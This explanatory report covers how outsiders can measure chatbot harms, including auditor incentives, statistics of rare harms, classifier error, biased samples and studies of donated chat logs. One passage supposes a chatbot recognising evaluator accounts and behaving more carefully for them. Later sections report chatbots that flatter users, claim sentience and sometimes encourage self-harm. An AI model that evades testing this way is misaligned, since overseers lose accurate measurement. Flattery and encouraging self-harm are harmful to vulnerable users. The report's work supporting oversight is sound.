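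AI evaluation still looks more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a 2024 workshop at which Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence complained that AI companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Lama Ahmad of OpenAI said her company recruited outsiders to look for faults in its models, worked with specialists such as government AI safety institutes, and funded outside research. She also said there was no clear way to tell which evaluators were trustworthy, or on which subjects.

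Developers can also reward or punish evaluators they don't fund. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites research showing that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that people who probe the models risk losing access or facing legal threats. An evaluator with a grant from a neutral charity may therefore still hesitate to publish a damaging result.

A "third party" may still be paid by the developer. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, use the term for anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys a system, regardless of who pays them. They also note that few standard processes yet exist for training and accrediting AI auditors. Accreditation would help buyers identify competent auditors, but certification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest.

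Several recent proposals borrow from other industries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends public registers of conflicts of interest, a waiting period for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit, and limits on the other services auditors can sell. It also describes AEF-1, a standard for AI evaluations that requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence. Disclosure may matter more here than in most industries because many experts on advanced AI own shares in the companies that build it. The limit on other services addresses the problem Fisman and colleagues found in China, because an AI auditor who hopes to sell consulting to a developer has much the same reason to be lenient as a firm hoping for a city contract.

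These safeguards are worth having, but Gujarat's rules were also strict on paper, and they failed while the plants chose and paid their auditors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) goes further and discusses how to separate who pays from who evaluates, by collecting money into a fund and distributing it to qualified organisations. Such a fund would be closer to the Gujarat experiment. To copy the experiment properly, the fund's managers would also have to assign evaluators to companies, guarantee the evaluators' access, and pay someone else to repeat some of the evaluations.

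### Behaviour that changes under measurement

An honest auditor with an accurate instrument can still get a misleading result if the polluter knows when to expect a visit. Many American air monitors run only one day in six, because running one every day costs about twice as much, and the EPA publishes the schedule in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days. The method works well because hardly anything else follows a six-day cycle. Traffic and factory shifts follow a seven-day cycle, so over a year the monitored days are spread about equally across the days of the week.

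The satellites detected 1.6% less particle pollution on monitored days than on unmonitored ones. The difference was over 7% when a county's recent readings had been close to the legal limit, and almost zero when its air had been good. It was absent around monitors that ran every day, and it disappeared when a monitor that ran one day in six closed. Local governments may have contributed, since on monitored days they were 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to cut polluting activities. An accurate reading from a monitored day may therefore be misleading about the year.

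A later report by the EPA's own watchdog, EPA OIG's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025), found that fine-particle pollution was on average 9% higher when monitors on a one-day-in-three schedule were off. It was also 4% higher when daily monitors were off, which a published calendar can't explain. Local agencies might be switching monitors off when they expect bad air, and *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) developed a statistical test for this. But the equipment might also fail more often in bad conditions, and EPA OIG did not accuse any particular site of cheating. The EPA agreed to EPA OIG's recommendations to stop circulating the calendar widely and to compare its monitors regularly with other sources of data.

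Local officials in China used to collect air pollution readings and send them to the central government without any checks, so they could leave out the worst hours or write down a lower number. From about 2012, the government connected the stations to a system that sent readings directly to Beijing. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2020), in *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, studied 654 stations in 123 cities and found that reported levels of PM10, which includes coarser particles than PM2.5, immediately rose by 35 µg/m³, or 35% of the average level after the change. The method of measuring PM10 had stayed the same and satellite readings showed no jump, so the air had probably been that dirty all along. Online searches for face masks and air filters rose too, although the government was also publicising air pollution at the time.

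The cheating continued after automation. Fisman and colleagues report that officials in the city of Xi'an were later caught stuffing cotton or gauze into the samplers, and that they sometimes took it out when the readings became suspiciously low.

An AI company could cheat by making its chatbot more careful with accounts it knows belong to testers, much as Volkswagen's software recognised a laboratory test, or by leaving awkward cases out of its reports. Some of this might happen without any plan to deceive, for example if engineers correct the chatbot's answers to a well-known set of test questions but not to similar ones.

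A researcher could test for special treatment by holding the same scripted conversations through two sets of accounts, one openly registered to an evaluator and one ordinary. If the chatbot fails less often on the registered accounts, over enough repetitions to rule out chance, then it or its developer is probably recognising the testers. This comparison would miss a chatbot that recognises the script itself, because it would behave just as carefully on both sets of accounts. Catching that would require data that doesn't come from a recognisable test, such as chat logs that real users donate after their conversations, which would serve the same purpose as the satellite data in Zou's study.

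The Chinese study also suggests that a sudden rise in a company's figures may come from a change in how it counts. If a developer starts to count harmful conversations automatically, its total may jump even if the product is no worse than before. Critics who treat the jump as new harm would give other developers a good reason not to improve their counting.

### When outsiders exaggerate

Outside monitors have incentives too. A campaign group may raise more money after an alarming finding than after a reassuring one, which gives it the opposite bias to the Gujarat auditors, who were paid by the plants they audited. Its findings can still be right. The Environmental Defense Fund's methane survey, for instance, agrees with other researchers' work. Findings from an AI monitor funded by campaigners need that kind of independent confirmation as much as a company's do.

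The choice of cases is a more common problem. *The Watchtower Imperative*, which argues for outside evaluation of AI, opens with two cases. In one, a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. In the other, a 14-year-old died by suicide after using an AI companion. Like the newspaper's list of ChatGPT crises, these cases don't show how often such harms occur. The paper then cites a rise in AI incident counts, from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and takes it as a sign that safety checks are falling behind. But AI use and press interest grew too, so the counts can't show whether AI became more dangerous per user.

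The paper's figures on teenagers show how a fair number can sound alarming. It states that about 20% of teenage users of AI companions spend at least as much time with them as with friends. In the underlying survey, 80% spent more time with friends and only 6% spent more time with the AI. The paper reaches 20% by adding the remaining 14%, assuming they divided their time equally. A footnote explains this, but a journalist quoting the 20% would probably leave the footnote out.

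Unpublished prompts are harder to excuse. If a group reports that a chatbot gave dangerous advice in 60 of 100 conversations but keeps the prompts secret, readers can't tell whether real users write anything similar, or whether the group tried 1,000 prompts and reported the worst 100. Some secrecy is defensible, because a developer can fix its answers to published prompts without making the chatbot safer in general. The EPA has the same problem with its published monitoring calendar. But a group can keep the prompts for future tests secret and still publish the ones it has already used.

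### Practices that answer these doubts

Suppose a university team wants to measure how often a chatbot mishandles a user in crisis. Before it starts, the team should publish its funders, its definition of a failure and the number of conversations it will hold. It can also publish a digital fingerprint of its prompts, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a word. The team can then keep the prompts private for now and prove later that it didn't swap them. Sealed sample kits in Flint similarly protected residents against charges of tampering. Some prompts should come from people who aren't in crisis, so the team can also detect a chatbot that treats every sad remark as an emergency.

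The team should then use ordinary accounts at random times and tell the developer only afterwards. Two people should label each conversation separately. A different group, paid by someone else, should relabel a random fifth of the conversations, the same share of readings that the engineering colleges repeated in Gujarat.

Afterwards, the team should publish half of the prompts and every result, including the conversations that went well. It can keep the other prompts for a repeat test and let an independent reviewer inspect them. It should also invite the developer to run its own classifier on the conversations and publish the labels.

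The team can do nearly all of this without the developer's help, although the extra labelling costs money and some developers may close the team's accounts. It can't make the developer share its labels, and it can't create a neutral fund to pay evaluators. Both would take voluntary agreement or a change in the law.

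## How many cases and how accurate a classifier does a rare harm require?

A monitor needs far more data to measure how common a rare harm is among real users than to test a chatbot with scripts, because nearly everyone in any sample of users will be unharmed. Suppose a harm affects 0.15% of a chatbot's users in a given week, or three in every 2,000. OpenAI published this figure in 2025 for users whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

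### The size of the sample

A random sample of 1,000 users, about the size of an opinion poll, would contain 1.5 cases on average, and more than one such sample in five would contain none. The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of cases, not the number of users. If a sample should contain 100 cases on average, chance makes the actual number vary with a standard deviation of about √100, or 10. The 95% margin is 1.96 standard deviations, so as a share of the estimate:

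relative margin = 1.96 ÷ √(number of cases)

With 100 cases, the margin of error is about 20% of the estimated rate. Finding 100 cases takes about 67,000 users (100 ÷ 0.0015), and the monitor could then report a rate of 0.15%, give or take 0.03 percentage points. Halving the margin would take four times as many users.

Kalra and Paddock did the same calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires data on 96 deaths. If the cars killed people as often as American drivers do, about 1.09 times per 100 million miles, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to produce that much data.

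A sample that is big enough for the whole population may be too small for a subgroup. If one user in ten is a teenager and the harm is equally common among them, the 67,000 users would include only about ten teenage cases, with a margin of error of over 60%. Small improvements are also hard to detect. If the rate fell by a fifth, the next sample of 67,000 would contain about 80 cases instead of 100, and chance could easily explain the difference.

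Ruling out a rate takes fewer users than measuring it. If the true rate is p, the chance that one random user is unaffected is 1 − p, and the chance that n users are all unaffected is (1 − p)ⁿ. A monitor who finds no cases can rule out any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The borderline is:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

The last step works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. Statisticians call the result, 3 ÷ p, the rule of three. For a rate of 0.15%, it gives 3 ÷ 0.0015, or 2,000 users. A monitor who examined only 500 users and found nothing could not rule out a rate of 0.5%. The rule assumes that the monitor recognises every case. A monitor who misses one case in ten needs about 2,200 users.

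Drug regulators use the rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance tells companies to estimate the frequency of these side effects this way and advises against using the rate at which doctors and patients report them. A small trial can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is, but the rule still gives an upper limit on the frequency, which a count of reports does not.

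### Errors in the classifier

Few teams have the resources to read the conversations of 67,000 people, so a classifier usually does most of the reviewing. Its sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of unaffected users that it doesn't flag. The table shows the results when a classifier with 90% sensitivity checks a million users, of whom 1,500 are real cases.

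| | Specificity 99.9% | Specificity 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 |
| Real cases missed | 150 | 150 |
| Unaffected users flagged | about 1,000 | about 4,990 |
| Measured rate | 0.235% | 0.63% |
| Share of flags that are real cases | 57% | 21% |

One classifier overstates the harm by more than half and the other by a factor of four, although both sound excellent. With 998,500 unaffected users, even a tiny error rate produces many false flags. A developer can reduce these by making its classifier stricter, but it will then miss more real cases. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and accepts some false positives to catch a useful share of the cases.

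A monitor who knows both error rates can correct for them. The measured rate consists of real cases that the classifier caught and unaffected users that it flagged by mistake:

measured rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, named after two researchers who published it in 1978:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

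For the second classifier, this is (0.00634 + 0.995 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.995 − 1), or 0.15%, which matches the true rate. But the correction depends on accurate error rates. If the monitor wrongly believed that the specificity was 99.4% instead of 99.5%, the same measured rate would give an estimate of 0.04%, and at 99.6% it would give 0.26%. Sensitivity matters much less here, since a guess of 80% instead of 90% would give 0.17%.

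Medical researchers made this mistake in April 2020, when they tested 3,330 residents of Santa Clara County, California, for coronavirus antibodies. Fifty people (1.5%) tested positive. After adjusting for the make-up of the sample, the researchers reported that between 2.5% and 4.2% of the county had been infected, at least 50 times the number of known cases. Gelman and Carpenter (2020), in *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity*, noted that the test had given 2 false positives among 401 people known to be uninfected. That is a rate of 0.5%, but with only two errors, the true rate could have been 1.5%, enough to explain every positive result in the study. Gelman and Carpenter's own 95% interval for the infection rate ran from 0 to 1.8%.

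A harm at 0.15% is ten times rarer than a positive result was in Santa Clara, so the classifier needs much more testing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a margin of error for AI judges that includes the uncertainty about their error rates. When the harm is rare and the classifier has already run on a huge number of users, their formula reduces to roughly:

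margin ≈ 1.96 × √(specificity × (1 − specificity) ÷ unaffected users checked) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a classifier's specificity is measured at 99.5% on 1,000 unaffected users checked by hand, the margin of error is about half a percentage point, more than three times the rate of the harm. Reducing the margin to 0.03 points would require checking about 265,000 unaffected users.

It takes less work to read a random sample of the flags. In the second column of the table, reviewing 500 flagged users would turn up about 106 real cases, so the monitor would estimate that about 21% of flags are real, give or take four points. Multiplying the share of users flagged, 0.63%, by 21% gives the rate of cases that the classifier caught, and dividing that by the sensitivity recovers the true rate of 0.15%.

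Sensitivity is the hardest of these numbers to measure, because the 150 missed cases are hidden among more than 993,000 unflagged users. If the monitor checks 2,000 of those users and finds no cases, the rate among unflagged users could still be as high as 0.15% by the rule of three. That would be nearly 1,500 missed cases, so the monitor cannot tell whether the classifier catches nine cases in ten or fewer than half.

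Sampling suspicious conversations more heavily helps reviewers find more cases. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) describes how to do this without biasing the estimate. If reviewers read high-scoring conversations at 50 times the rate of the rest, each case they find there counts one-fiftieth as much. However, drawing such a sample requires the classifier's scores for the whole log, and the sample may still contain too few cases. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each AI agent test in a set. The researchers struggled to reach 100 confirmed problems, and their estimates of sensitivity remained imprecise.

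Validation of a rare-harm classifier should measure missed cases as well as false alarms. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, did limited validation of the classifiers for its rarest harms. It argues that a classifier prone to false positives would have flagged far more conversations. This is a good argument, since a classifier that flags 0.2% of conversations can't be wrongly flagging many more than 0.2% of the harmless ones. But a low flag rate doesn't show how many cases the classifier missed. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge that checked the work of customer-transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the known defect patterns, and it flagged nothing in one batch. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't help with a batch like that, because there are no flags to scale up.

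All this assumes that human readers can reliably identify a case. OpenAI found that its clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a chatbot's response was desirable. Judging whether a user is in crisis is a different task, but if experts disagree as often about that, the classifier's error rate can't be measured to within a tenth of a percentage point.

### A week or a year

A weekly rate of 0.15% is compatible with very different yearly rates. If the same people are affected every week, the yearly rate is also 0.15%. If each week's cases are independent, a user's chance of being unaffected for 52 weeks is 0.9985⁵², or 92.5%, so 7.5% of users are affected in a year. For a chatbot with 800 million regular users, the yearly total would be 1.2 million people in the first case and 60 million in the second.

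The truth probably lies between these extremes, and it depends on how often the harm recurs in the same person. If the same users are active all year:

yearly rate = 52 × weekly rate ÷ average number of affected weeks per affected person

With an average of four affected weeks, the yearly rate is just under 2%. In reality, people start and stop using a chatbot. Someone who uses it every day is also more likely to appear in a given week's figures than someone who tries it twice a year.

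Counting everyone a classifier flags during the year doesn't solve the problem, because false flags also accumulate. At 99.9% specificity, an unaffected user has about a 5% chance of at least one false flag in 52 weeks if errors occur at random. If the harm recurs among the same 0.15% of people, the yearly list would contain more than 30 unaffected users for every real case.

### Why more volunteers don't help

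The calculations above assume a random sample, but outside monitors usually have volunteers. Suppose people who have suffered the harm are twice as likely as others to donate their chat logs. The rate among donors will then be close to 0.30%, or about double the true rate. With 67,000 donors, the monitor would report a 95% range of roughly 0.26% to 0.34%. With 6.7 million, the range would narrow to between 0.295% and 0.304%, but the estimate would be just as biased. The bias could also go the other way, because people in crisis may not want to help with research and people who have died can't donate their logs.

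Large surveys of COVID-19 vaccination were sometimes much less accurate than small ones. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021) found that a survey of Facebook users with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points in May 2021, while a carefully recruited panel of about 1,000 people was accurate. At its worst, the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37% in a survey with about 25,000 respondents and 14% in one with about 2,700.

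Researchers can reweight volunteers to match the population's ages, sexes and addresses. This helps if those are the differences that matter, but as Gelman and Carpenter point out, no adjustment can remove the bias of an opt-in sample without strong assumptions. Weighting by age won't help if distressed 20-year-olds donate data more often than other 20-year-olds.

A biased sample can still be good for comparisons. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply defending the Facebook survey, accepts that size doesn't guarantee accuracy but argues that the survey was much more useful for tasks such as deciding which areas needed resources. If the rate among a chatbot's donors doubled after an update, the update might well be the cause, as long as the same sort of people were donating before and after. But a newspaper story about the update could change who donates.

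### Estimating the cases that nobody found

Capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals, estimates a total from two incomplete lists. Suppose one list of people harmed by a chatbot has 120 names, another has 80, and 16 names are on both. The first list contains 16 of the 80 people on the second, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of everyone harmed, the total is 120 ÷ 0.2:

total = 120 × 80 ÷ 16 = 600

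Together, the two lists include 184 different people, so 416 are on neither. *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* applied the method to official and church records to estimate unreported deaths.

Estimating missed cases from the overlap between two lists can work well with press reports. Feldman, Gruskin and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying underreporting of law-enforcement-related deaths in United States vital statistics*, compared death certificates with *The Guardian*'s list of people killed by American police in 2015. After removing 60 of the newspaper's 1,146 cases that didn't fit the official definition, they estimated that 487 deaths were on both lists, 599 only on the newspaper's and 36 only in the official data. Multiplying 599 by 36 and dividing by 487 gives an estimate of 44 deaths on neither list, for a total of 1,166. The newspaper's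 list included 93% of that total and the official data included 45%.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a person more likely to be on the other. Lists of AI harms that rely on the press break this assumption, because a death that leads to a lawsuit and national coverage will probably appear on both, while an unpublicized breakdown appears on neither. Suppose there are 600 cases, of which 100 are newsworthy. The first list includes 80 of the newsworthy cases and 40 of the others, and the second includes 60 and 20. Even if the lists are independent within each group, they will share about 50 names, and the estimate will be 120 × 80 ÷ 50, or 192. Since the two lists together name about 150 people, the monitor would conclude that they had found most of the cases when they had missed three-quarters of them.

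Feldman and colleagues had the same worry, because police departments supply information to both reporters and coroners. They repeated the calculation using the strongest link between lists found in an earlier study of killings in Syria, and the total rose only to 1,233. The total changed little because the newspaper had already found nearly everyone on the official list, but AI monitors are unlikely to have a list that complete.

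The two main public catalogues of AI harm would be a poor choice for the two lists. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counted 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database and 9,218 in the OECD's monitor. The two divide events into entries differently, which makes it hard to tell which entries match. Missing 8 of the 16 shared names in the first example would double the estimate to 1,200. Incident databases also rely on media coverage and overrepresent large, English-speaking companies, according to *Whose Risks Count?* (2026).

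With more lists, researchers can model some of the dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) used several reporting channels and accounted for worse disasters being more likely to reach all of them. It estimated that official records covered 62% to 81% of deaths but only 53% to 72% of fatal incidents. Someone monitoring AI harms could try to combine press reports with coroners' files and records from psychiatric wards, if staff there asked patients about chatbots. But no statistical model can estimate how many cases there are of a kind that never reaches any list.

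### What an outsider can work out alone

An outsider can measure how often a chatbot fails on scripted conversations and, if it never fails, use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate. They can also measure a classifier's errors on any conversations they have, although the results may not hold for typical users. Capture-recapture can estimate the total number of cases without the developer's help, given two lists that don't share a source. An outsider could also estimate prevalence by surveying a random sample of the public, but the survey would need to reach about 67,000 users of the chatbot, and they would have to recognise the harm and be willing to admit it.

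Several other quantities each need just one number from the developer. A weekly rate needs the number of weekly users, and converting it to a yearly rate needs the average number of affected weeks per person. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a public system for reporting AI harms. They expect it to uncover problems that nobody had thought to look for, but say that social media posts can't show absolute prevalence without real usage data.

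If the developer has published the share of users its classifier flags, multiplying that by the share of flags its reviewers confirmed gives a minimum for the true rate. For example, if the classifier flagged 0.15% of users and 57% of the flags were real, at least 0.086% of users would be affected. If the developer also ran the same classifier on donated logs, comparing the two flag rates could show how much the donors differ from users overall.

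By contrast, a developer's published figure for sensitivity would be worth little unless someone had searched many unflagged conversations for missed cases, and only the developer can give anyone access to those conversations.

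## What can outsiders measure without the developer's data?

Without a developer's records, outsiders can question a chatbot through an ordinary account, read chat logs that users donate, collect reports from people who believe a chatbot harmed them, or study public posts, news stories and surveys. These methods are better for identifying kinds of harm than for estimating how often each occurs, because most rely on people who came forward or events that reached the news.

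### Questioning chatbots as an ordinary user

A researcher can write questions that real users might ask, put each one to a chatbot in a new conversation, and have people score the answers against fixed criteria. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC used this method to test answers about the news. Their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), gives results from 22 broadcasters working in 18 countries and 14 languages.

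The organisers chose 30 questions from audiences' searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "Who is the Pope?", without regard to difficulty. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put them to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. One broadcaster did this in two languages, so there were 23 sets of 30 questions for each of four assistants, or 2,760 possible answers. Journalists scored 2,709 of them.

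The journalists didn't know which assistant had written an answer. They rated its accuracy and sourcing, whether it separated opinion from fact, whether it added a slant that its sources lacked, and whether it gave enough context. On each point, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues. A significant accuracy issue, for example, was one that could materially mislead the reader. Each broadcaster's project team then checked every rating of "significant issues".

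Overall, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. The table shows what share had a significant issue of any kind, what share had one with sourcing, and what share had one with factual accuracy.

| | Any kind | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 17% |

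Gemini looks by far the worst, but mainly because of its sourcing. It had the lowest rate of serious factual errors, although it misquoted its sources more often than the others. Counting misquotations as inaccuracies raises the overall figure from 17% to 20%. How the assistants rank therefore depends heavily on which failure matters most to the reader.

The study is good evidence that these assistants often made mistakes on ordinary questions in many countries. It can't show how often they made mistakes in real use, because that depends on what people ask. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. All 2,709 answers were to the same 30 questions, so a different 30 might have produced quite a different overall rate.

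The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own news sites where possible, which few users would do. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from reading their sites but lifted the blocks for the test. An ordinary user's assistant might therefore do worse on the same question.

Broadcasters also compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the report calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their work. Hiding the assistants' names kept journalists from favouring one company, but they could still have been too harsh on all four. A second panel with no stake in the news business could rescore some of the answers to check for this.

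Even a correct error rate would not show how often chatbots harm people. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news. Multiplying that by an error rate of 45% would not give the share of people whom a chatbot had misled, because that share also depends on how many questions people asked, whether they believed the replies, and whether they checked them.

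Repeating a test can show whether a product is getting better. The BBC had run an earlier round on its own, and the share of answers with significant issues in the BBC's results fell from 51% in that round to 37% in the larger study. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the larger study's organisers had to set their questions further in advance and so included fewer fast-moving stories, which are harder for assistants. The results also date quickly. OpenAI had replaced the model behind free ChatGPT by the time the report came out in October 2025, yet the EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July 2026.

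Outsiders can test chatbots by asking them the same questions every day. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* describes how Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, did this for ten weeks with several leading chatbots. Its staff scored repeated answers to 22 questions by hand, including some on voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were reliable, but some presented old information as current or gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Daily testing can also catch a chatbot that answers a question correctly one day and incorrectly the next, which a single round of testing would miss.

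### Reading donated chat logs

Researchers can study harms that develop over months of conversation by asking users to download and share their chat histories, since scripted questions are poorly suited to these harms. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said, or whose families said, that a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations.

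Some of the 19 volunteered through an online survey that ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, which removed identifying details first. The researchers left out logs that weren't in English, were hard to process, or showed no sign of delusions. Journalists had already investigated some of the cases and confirmed the events the logs described.

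The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 53 labels for what users and chatbots did, which they later cut to 28. The labels cover:

- sycophancy, such as telling users that their ideas have historic importance;
- declarations of love or friendship, by either side;
- delusional content, including claims that the chatbot is conscious;
- talk of suicide, self-harm or violence, and the chatbot's response;
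- users' statements about isolation or a psychiatric diagnosis.

An AI model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, read each message along with the three before it and scored from 0 to 10 how well each label fitted. A label usually counted if it scored at least 7, but labels about harm needed at least 9.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Chatbot was sycophantic | More than 70% of its messages |
| Chatbot attached grand significance to the user or the conversation | 37.5% of its messages |
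| Chatbot presented itself as sentient | 21.2% of its messages |
| User showed delusional thinking | 15.5% of user messages |
| Chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help | 56.4% of cases in which a user expressed suicidal thoughts |
| Chatbot encouraged or assisted self-harm | 9.9% of the same cases |
| Chatbot discouraged violence | 16.7% of cases in which a user expressed violent thoughts |

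It is unclear how often the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts, because Moore and colleagues give the rate as a third of cases in their introduction and 17% in one later passage. The 17% may be a slip, since it nearly matches the share of cases in which the chatbot discouraged violence.

The labels are fairly reliable on average. When researchers labelled 560 messages by hand, the program matched their majority label 78% of the time. But on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, the program and the researchers agreed barely more than chance would predict, so figures for that label are unreliable. Two researchers read every message the program had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal flags and 82 of 133 violent ones. This check couldn't reveal cases the program had missed.

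None of these percentages estimates prevalence among users in general. The 19 people showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages, but the researchers had chosen them because they had delusions. If the sample had included a thousand ordinary users, the figure would probably have been tiny. The pooled percentages also give more weight to the heaviest users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages.

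The logs can't show how dangerous a chatbot's behaviour is either. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to have feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. Suppose that among a million users, 100 develop delusions, and the chatbot has told 95 of them that it has feelings. If it has also told 50,000 unharmed users, 0.2% of those who heard the claim developed delusions. If it has told 500 unharmed users, the figure is 16%. A researcher who sees only the logs of harmed users would get the same 95% in both cases. To tell the two cases apart, the researcher would need logs from unharmed users, labelled in the same way.

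Donated logs are much better for establishing what happened in a case, because they preserve the exact words and their order. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times more likely than usual to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times more likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also lasted more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Moore and colleagues treat this link as a correlation. The romance may have kept people talking, but people who were already deeply attached may also have been more likely both to declare love and to keep talking.

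### Collecting reports of harm

Many people who believe a chatbot harmed them can't or won't share their logs, but they may fill in a form. The Human Line Project put one on its website for the people affected and their families and friends. Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed the responses from August 2025 to February 2026. They removed duplicates, empty forms and accounts with too little detail, which left 185 of 237 responses. Ninety-five were first-hand, and 90 came from someone else, usually a relative or partner.

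Two clinically experienced raters read each account and recorded what it described, and a third settled their disagreements. They found clear descriptions of delusional beliefs in 102 of the 185 accounts (55%). In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Of all the accounts, 57% described social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four described a death by suicide.

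Accounts like these can reveal consequences that may not appear in a chat log, such as a divorce. They also raise questions for further research, such as whether chatbots can harm people with no history of psychosis. Only 6% of the accounts mentioned an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, but many respondents may have left one out. Raters thought that 45% of accounts described a new mental illness, but the first two raters agreed only weakly on which ones before a third stepped in.

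The answers also depended on who was reporting. Isolation appears in 84% of accounts by relatives and others but only 31% of first-hand accounts. People experiencing a delusion may not notice that they have withdrawn, or families may be more likely to report the worst cases. The wording may also matter, because the form included direct questions to relatives and friends about whether the person had become isolated and whether the person had said the AI was conscious. Belief in a conscious AI was the most common theme among the delusions, but some respondents might not have mentioned it without the question.

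In most of the 86 accounts with a usable date, the harm began between April and September 2025. That April, OpenAI released an unusually sycophantic version of ChatGPT and let it remember earlier chats. But the number of users was also growing, and people may have been more likely to report recent harm to the form, which opened in August. The dates therefore justify investigating those changes, but they are not evidence that the changes caused the harm.

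Morrin and colleagues call their results preliminary and warn against using them to estimate prevalence or causation. They also disclose that one author runs the Human Line Project and that two have received OpenAI funding for other research. The Human Line Project also supplied logs to Moore and colleagues, so some people may appear in both studies. Agreement between the studies is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two unrelated sources would be.

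Medical records depend less on who decides to fill in a form. Moore and colleagues cite a review of a large sample of psychiatric case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. A hospital knows how many patients it treated, so it could calculate the rate of such cases. That rate would still be too low if clinicians didn't ask patients about chatbots.

### Turning reports into a warning system

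The Human Line Project's form ran for six months before the researchers analysed the results. The public reporting system that Dai and colleagues propose, aggregated individual reporting, would be permanent and has three components:

1. Individual reporting: people who use an AI system, or whom it affects, describe specific experiences with it.
2. Aggregation for evaluation: whoever runs the scheme combines the reports over time to learn how the system behaves.
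3. Evaluation-conditional action: certain patterns in the reports lead to action, such as an investigation or the withdrawal of a new model.

One model for outside monitoring is VAERS, the US government's reporting system for vaccine side effects. Health officials look for side effects that people report more often than expected after a particular vaccine, then investigate. When COVID-19 vaccination began, doctors noticed heart inflammation in individual patients, and later analysis of VAERS reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men.

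Collecting complaints isn't enough by itself. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint to the bank or other company concerned, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying patterns in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that resulted from the database as a whole. They blame the database's focus on settling complaints one at a time.

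The vaccine comparison has a weakness. Health officials can find out roughly how many people received a vaccine, but a charity collecting reports about a chatbot would not know how many people had used it for, say, emotional support. It might notice that reports of delusions had risen from 5% to 20% of all its reports after an update. That would justify a closer look, but a television programme about delusions could also have caused the rise.

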